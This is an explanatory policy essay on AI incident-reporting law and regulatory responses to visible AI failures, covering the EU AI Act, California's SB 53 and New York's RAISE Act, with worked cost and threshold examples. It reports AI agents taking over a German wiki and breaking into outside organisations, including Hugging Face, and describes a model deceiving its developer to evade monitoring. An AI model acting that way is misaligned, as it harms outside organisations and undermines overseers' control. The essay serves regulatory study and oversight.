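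Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for everything else. They would also use existing channels where possible, so reports of a failure in an AI medical device would go to the drug and device regulator. Wei and Heim add that learning and accountability usually need separate systems, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them.

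### The law in December 2026

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents. New York's takes effect in 2027.

| Law | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports |
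| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, which train the most powerful models, report "critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
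| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers report incidents under California's definition | The state | 72 hours, according to the governor's office | Annual reports from a state oversight office |

Under the European definition, a serious incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses do not count. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns of the incident, but the provider must report sooner if it establishes that the AI system probably caused it.

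The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, left Article 55 on its original timetable. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The final text on EUR-Lex postpones only three sections of the Act, and Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is not in any of them. However, those sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to until they take effect. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, listed incident reporting among the delayed duties.

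According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the new date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. A credit-scoring model that a private lender bought in 2027 and never changed could therefore keep penalising applicants for their postcodes without its supplier ever having to report it.

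California's law covers four kinds of incident. The first three are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI in this way.

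Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two kinds of European report go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine them, and that neither state requires individual reports to be made public. They wrote in May 2026 that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports. Wei and Heim also count South Korea and China, where providers of generative AI must report illegal content to the government. The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as an incident.

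### The first European reports

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The first known report to the Commission under these powers concerned the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over in May. By 7 September the Commission had received OpenAI's report and was looking into the incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). A spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had filed it. The date matters because the law requires reporting "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they mentioned it publicly.

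OpenAI may not have been clearly obliged to report the German wiki incident. The company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the code allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, but has no obvious deadline for misbehaviour that does no measurable damage. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called for common industry standards and promised its own disclosure framework within weeks.

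The Commission was in contact with OpenAI about another case, the RubyGems incident, but had received no formal report, a spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The article notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that broke into outside organisations, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. One difficulty is that Article 55 covers models on the market, and OpenAI said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're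 Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable anyway, but that similar future incidents may not be.

These cases are far too few to show how common serious incidents are. The public learned of the wiki report, and of the lack of a RubyGems report, from Commission spokespeople, so outsiders cannot use either to calculate a rate. California's first annual summary is not due until 2027, and it would help little more if it named no companies and gave no usage figures.

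### How reporting rules go wrong

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), which announced draft guidance on Article 73, lists the aims as early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust. Early detection and accountability can conflict, because a company that expects punishment has a reason not to report incidents. For general-purpose models, the Commission has tried to reduce this problem by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but that assurance may not stop customers from leaving or families from suing.

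Suppose disclosure would cost a company €5 million in lost business, and it sees a 10% chance that outsiders will discover a failure it hides. If they do, it will lose the same business and pay a fine, F. Hiding the failure is cheaper unless:

0.1 × (F + €5 million) > €5 million

To deter a company from hiding a failure, the fine would have to exceed €45 million. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover allows a fine that large only for companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a fine just over €5 million would be enough. Protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers may therefore do more for honest reporting than raising fines. The fine should still be for hiding the failure rather than for having one.

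A broad definition of an incident covers diffuse harm that a narrow one misses, but it can produce more reports than a regulator can read. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots gave 4 million undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025. If companies had to report each one and officials spent ten minutes on each report, reading them all would occupy about 370 full-time staff for a year.

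For such common failures, sampling works better than individual reports. If the true rate is 8%, a random sample of 1,000 relevant conversations will usually give an estimate within two percentage points, and one official could read them in about a month. The regulator could still require separate reports of deaths and other severe harms.

Publishing raw counts can also make the most candid company look the worst. Suppose one company finds and reports 90 of its 100 failures, while another finds and reports only 20 of its 400. The first would appear to have more than four times as many failures as the second, when it actually had a quarter as many. An auditor could estimate how much each company misses by planting known failures in its logs and checking how many its monitors catch. If the monitors caught 90% at the first company and 5% at the second, dividing the reported counts by those shares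 would recover the true totals of 100 and 400. Real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the correction would be rough. Dividing the corrected totals by how much each company's systems are used would then allow a fairer comparison.

### Steps after a visible failure

The procedure below combines published methods with some new steps. The last column gives the basis for each step, and "synthesis" marks the parts that have no cited source.

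| Step | What to find out or decide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish the facts | What happened, whether an AI system was running, and whether its behaviour contributed | Ezell and colleagues; Hoffmann |
| 2. Name the evidential use | Whether the failure is meant to prove a possibility, diagnose a weakness or support a forecast | Synthesis |
| 3. Find the denominator | How many uses could have led to this harm | Mengesha and colleagues |
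| 4. Check recurrence and shared causes | Whether it has happened before, and which other systems have the same fault | Nuclear precursor analysis; its use for AI in this way is synthesis |
| 5. Choose a response | Which measure does best on expected loss, reversibility and what a pause would teach | Standard decision theory; the combination is synthesis |

The second step determines how much work the other steps need. Proving that something is possible requires only well-established facts. A diagnosis also requires the causal chain, and a forecast requires both of these as well as the third and fourth steps.

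Officials sometimes have to choose a temporary response before finishing the earlier steps, and reversibility matters most in that case. They can lift a restriction on one function next week, but a developer that closes down may never reopen. Doing nothing can also be irreversible if the next failure could kill someone. An expiry date helps keep a temporary measure from becoming permanent by default.

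The value of a pause also depends on what people learn during it. If a company takes a system out of use altogether, it stops the harm but also stops collecting evidence about how the system behaves. Under California's freeway order, for instance, Waymo would have to demonstrate a fix without driverless freeway trips, using simulations, closed tracks or cars with human drivers ready to take over. Keeping a system running under supervision can protect people while letting the company measure how often it fails.

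Once there are trend estimates, the response can be checked against Mengesha and colleagues' categories. If exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, Mengesha and colleagues call for urgent attention, more monitoring and possibly regulation. If exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, a pattern they call *Concentrating*, they recommend protecting the people still at risk. A harm that is falling on both measures may need no new intervention. These categories describe trends between two periods, so a single failure is not enough to assign a harm to one.

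### A two-week check and a one-year ban

In an invented case, 500 companies use the same AI agent to pay their bills. One of them loses €30,000 after a forged email changes a supplier's bank details. No one can tell from the records whether the agent or an employee accepted the change. The agent's developer had estimated a 10% chance that such emails could fool the agent. The loss is only 1.2 times as likely if the agent has this fault as if it doesn't, so the estimate rises to 11.8% under Bayes' rule.

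The developer considers having a person approve every large payment to a new account. There are 1,000 of these a week, and each check costs €30. If the fault exists, it will send about one such payment a week to a thief, at an average loss of €1 million. The reviewers would catch 90% of these payments. Over two weeks:

cost of checking: 2 × 1,000 × €30 = €60,000

expected loss prevented: 0.118 × 0.9 × 2 × €1 million ≈ €212,000

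The check is worthwhile, and it already was the day before the theft, when the expected saving was €180,000. The failure barely changed the probability and mainly prompted someone to do the calculation.

The results of these checks also help the developer decide when to end the restriction. Checking costs €30,000 a week and would prevent €900,000 of losses a week if the fault exists, so it pays for itself if the probability of the fault is above 3.3%. If the reviewers find no misdirected payments in the first week, the probability falls to about 5.1%, which is still high enough to continue. After a second clean week it falls to about 2.2%, and the developer can stop. If the reviewers find the agent sending money to a thief, they will know the fault exists and can keep checking until engineers fix it.

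Suppose a minister reacts to the same theft by banning all AI agents from making payments for a year. There are ten developers, each with 500 customers, and the agents save each customer €40,000 a year. The ban would cost €200 million. Even if every developer's agent had the same 11.8% chance of the fault, and nobody would otherwise discover it all year, the expected loss would be:

10 × 0.118 × 52 × €1 million ≈ €61 million

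The ban would cost more than three times its expected savings. Running the two-week check at all ten developers would cost €600,000. People would also learn very little about the agents during a ban, because the agents would not be making payments.

A small chance of a much larger disaster could reverse this result. If the agents also had a 1.4% chance of causing a €10 billion collapse within the year, removing that risk would be worth another €140 million, enough to make the ban roughly break even. The case for a broad ban therefore depends on the evidence for that 1.4%, and a €30,000 theft provides almost none. Before banning the agents, the minister should also ask whether limiting how much money they can move in an hour would prevent the same collapse for less.

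### Thresholds fixed in advance

Regulators and companies can decide before a failure what would make them act. If a rule had already required grounding any new aircraft above a stated level of risk, the Federal Aviation Administration would have found it harder to justify letting the 737 MAX fly after the Lion Air crash. The same rule could also keep regulators from grounding a safe aircraft because of one frightening video.

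Choosing a threshold means accepting some mistakes. Suppose a regulator tolerates an average of two robotaxi entries into closed lanes a month, and investigates whenever the monthly count reaches a set number. If entries are independent, the Poisson distribution gives these chances:

| Entries that trigger an investigation | At least one false alarm in a year, if the average stays at two | Trigger in a given month, if the average rises to six |
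|---|---|---|
| Five | 48% | 71% |
| Six | 18% | 55% |

A regulator should choose a threshold of five if it thinks investigations cost little and missed problems are dangerous. But cars with the same software can fail together, so counting dates or separate closures would fit the formula better than counting cars. The regulator would also have to adjust the threshold as the fleet grew, or the count would eventually reach it just because the cars were driving more.

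A threshold can also be too high for the harm it is meant to catch. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that contributed to several suicides over time might never have reached that threshold, because each death would be a separate event. The final law dropped these figures and adopted California's definition, but most of that definition still requires death, injury or catastrophic harm.

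The main objection to fixed thresholds is that people can set them only for failures they have thought of. For example, probably nobody has written a rule about how many edits an AI agent may make to an abandoned German wiki. Companies may also neglect whatever a threshold doesn't measure, or classify events so that they fall just below it.

One answer is to add a reporting threshold for surprise. American drug regulators already classify harmful events partly by whether anyone has seen them before, as Gailmard and colleagues note. AI developers could similarly have to report any serious behaviour that their written safety assessment had ruled out or failed to consider, even if it did no harm. Surprising events will often turn out to be harmless, so a report should trigger an investigation, not an automatic ban. The threshold would also give companies a reason to write vague assessments that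 rule nothing out, so an outsider would have to check the assessments before release.

Thresholds need regular revision too. Gailmard and colleagues suggest expiry dates and compulsory reviews. They cite California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric data. Reviewing thresholds on a fixed schedule makes it harder to loosen them just after a company has crossed one, or to tighten them while a video of a failure is getting widespread news coverage.
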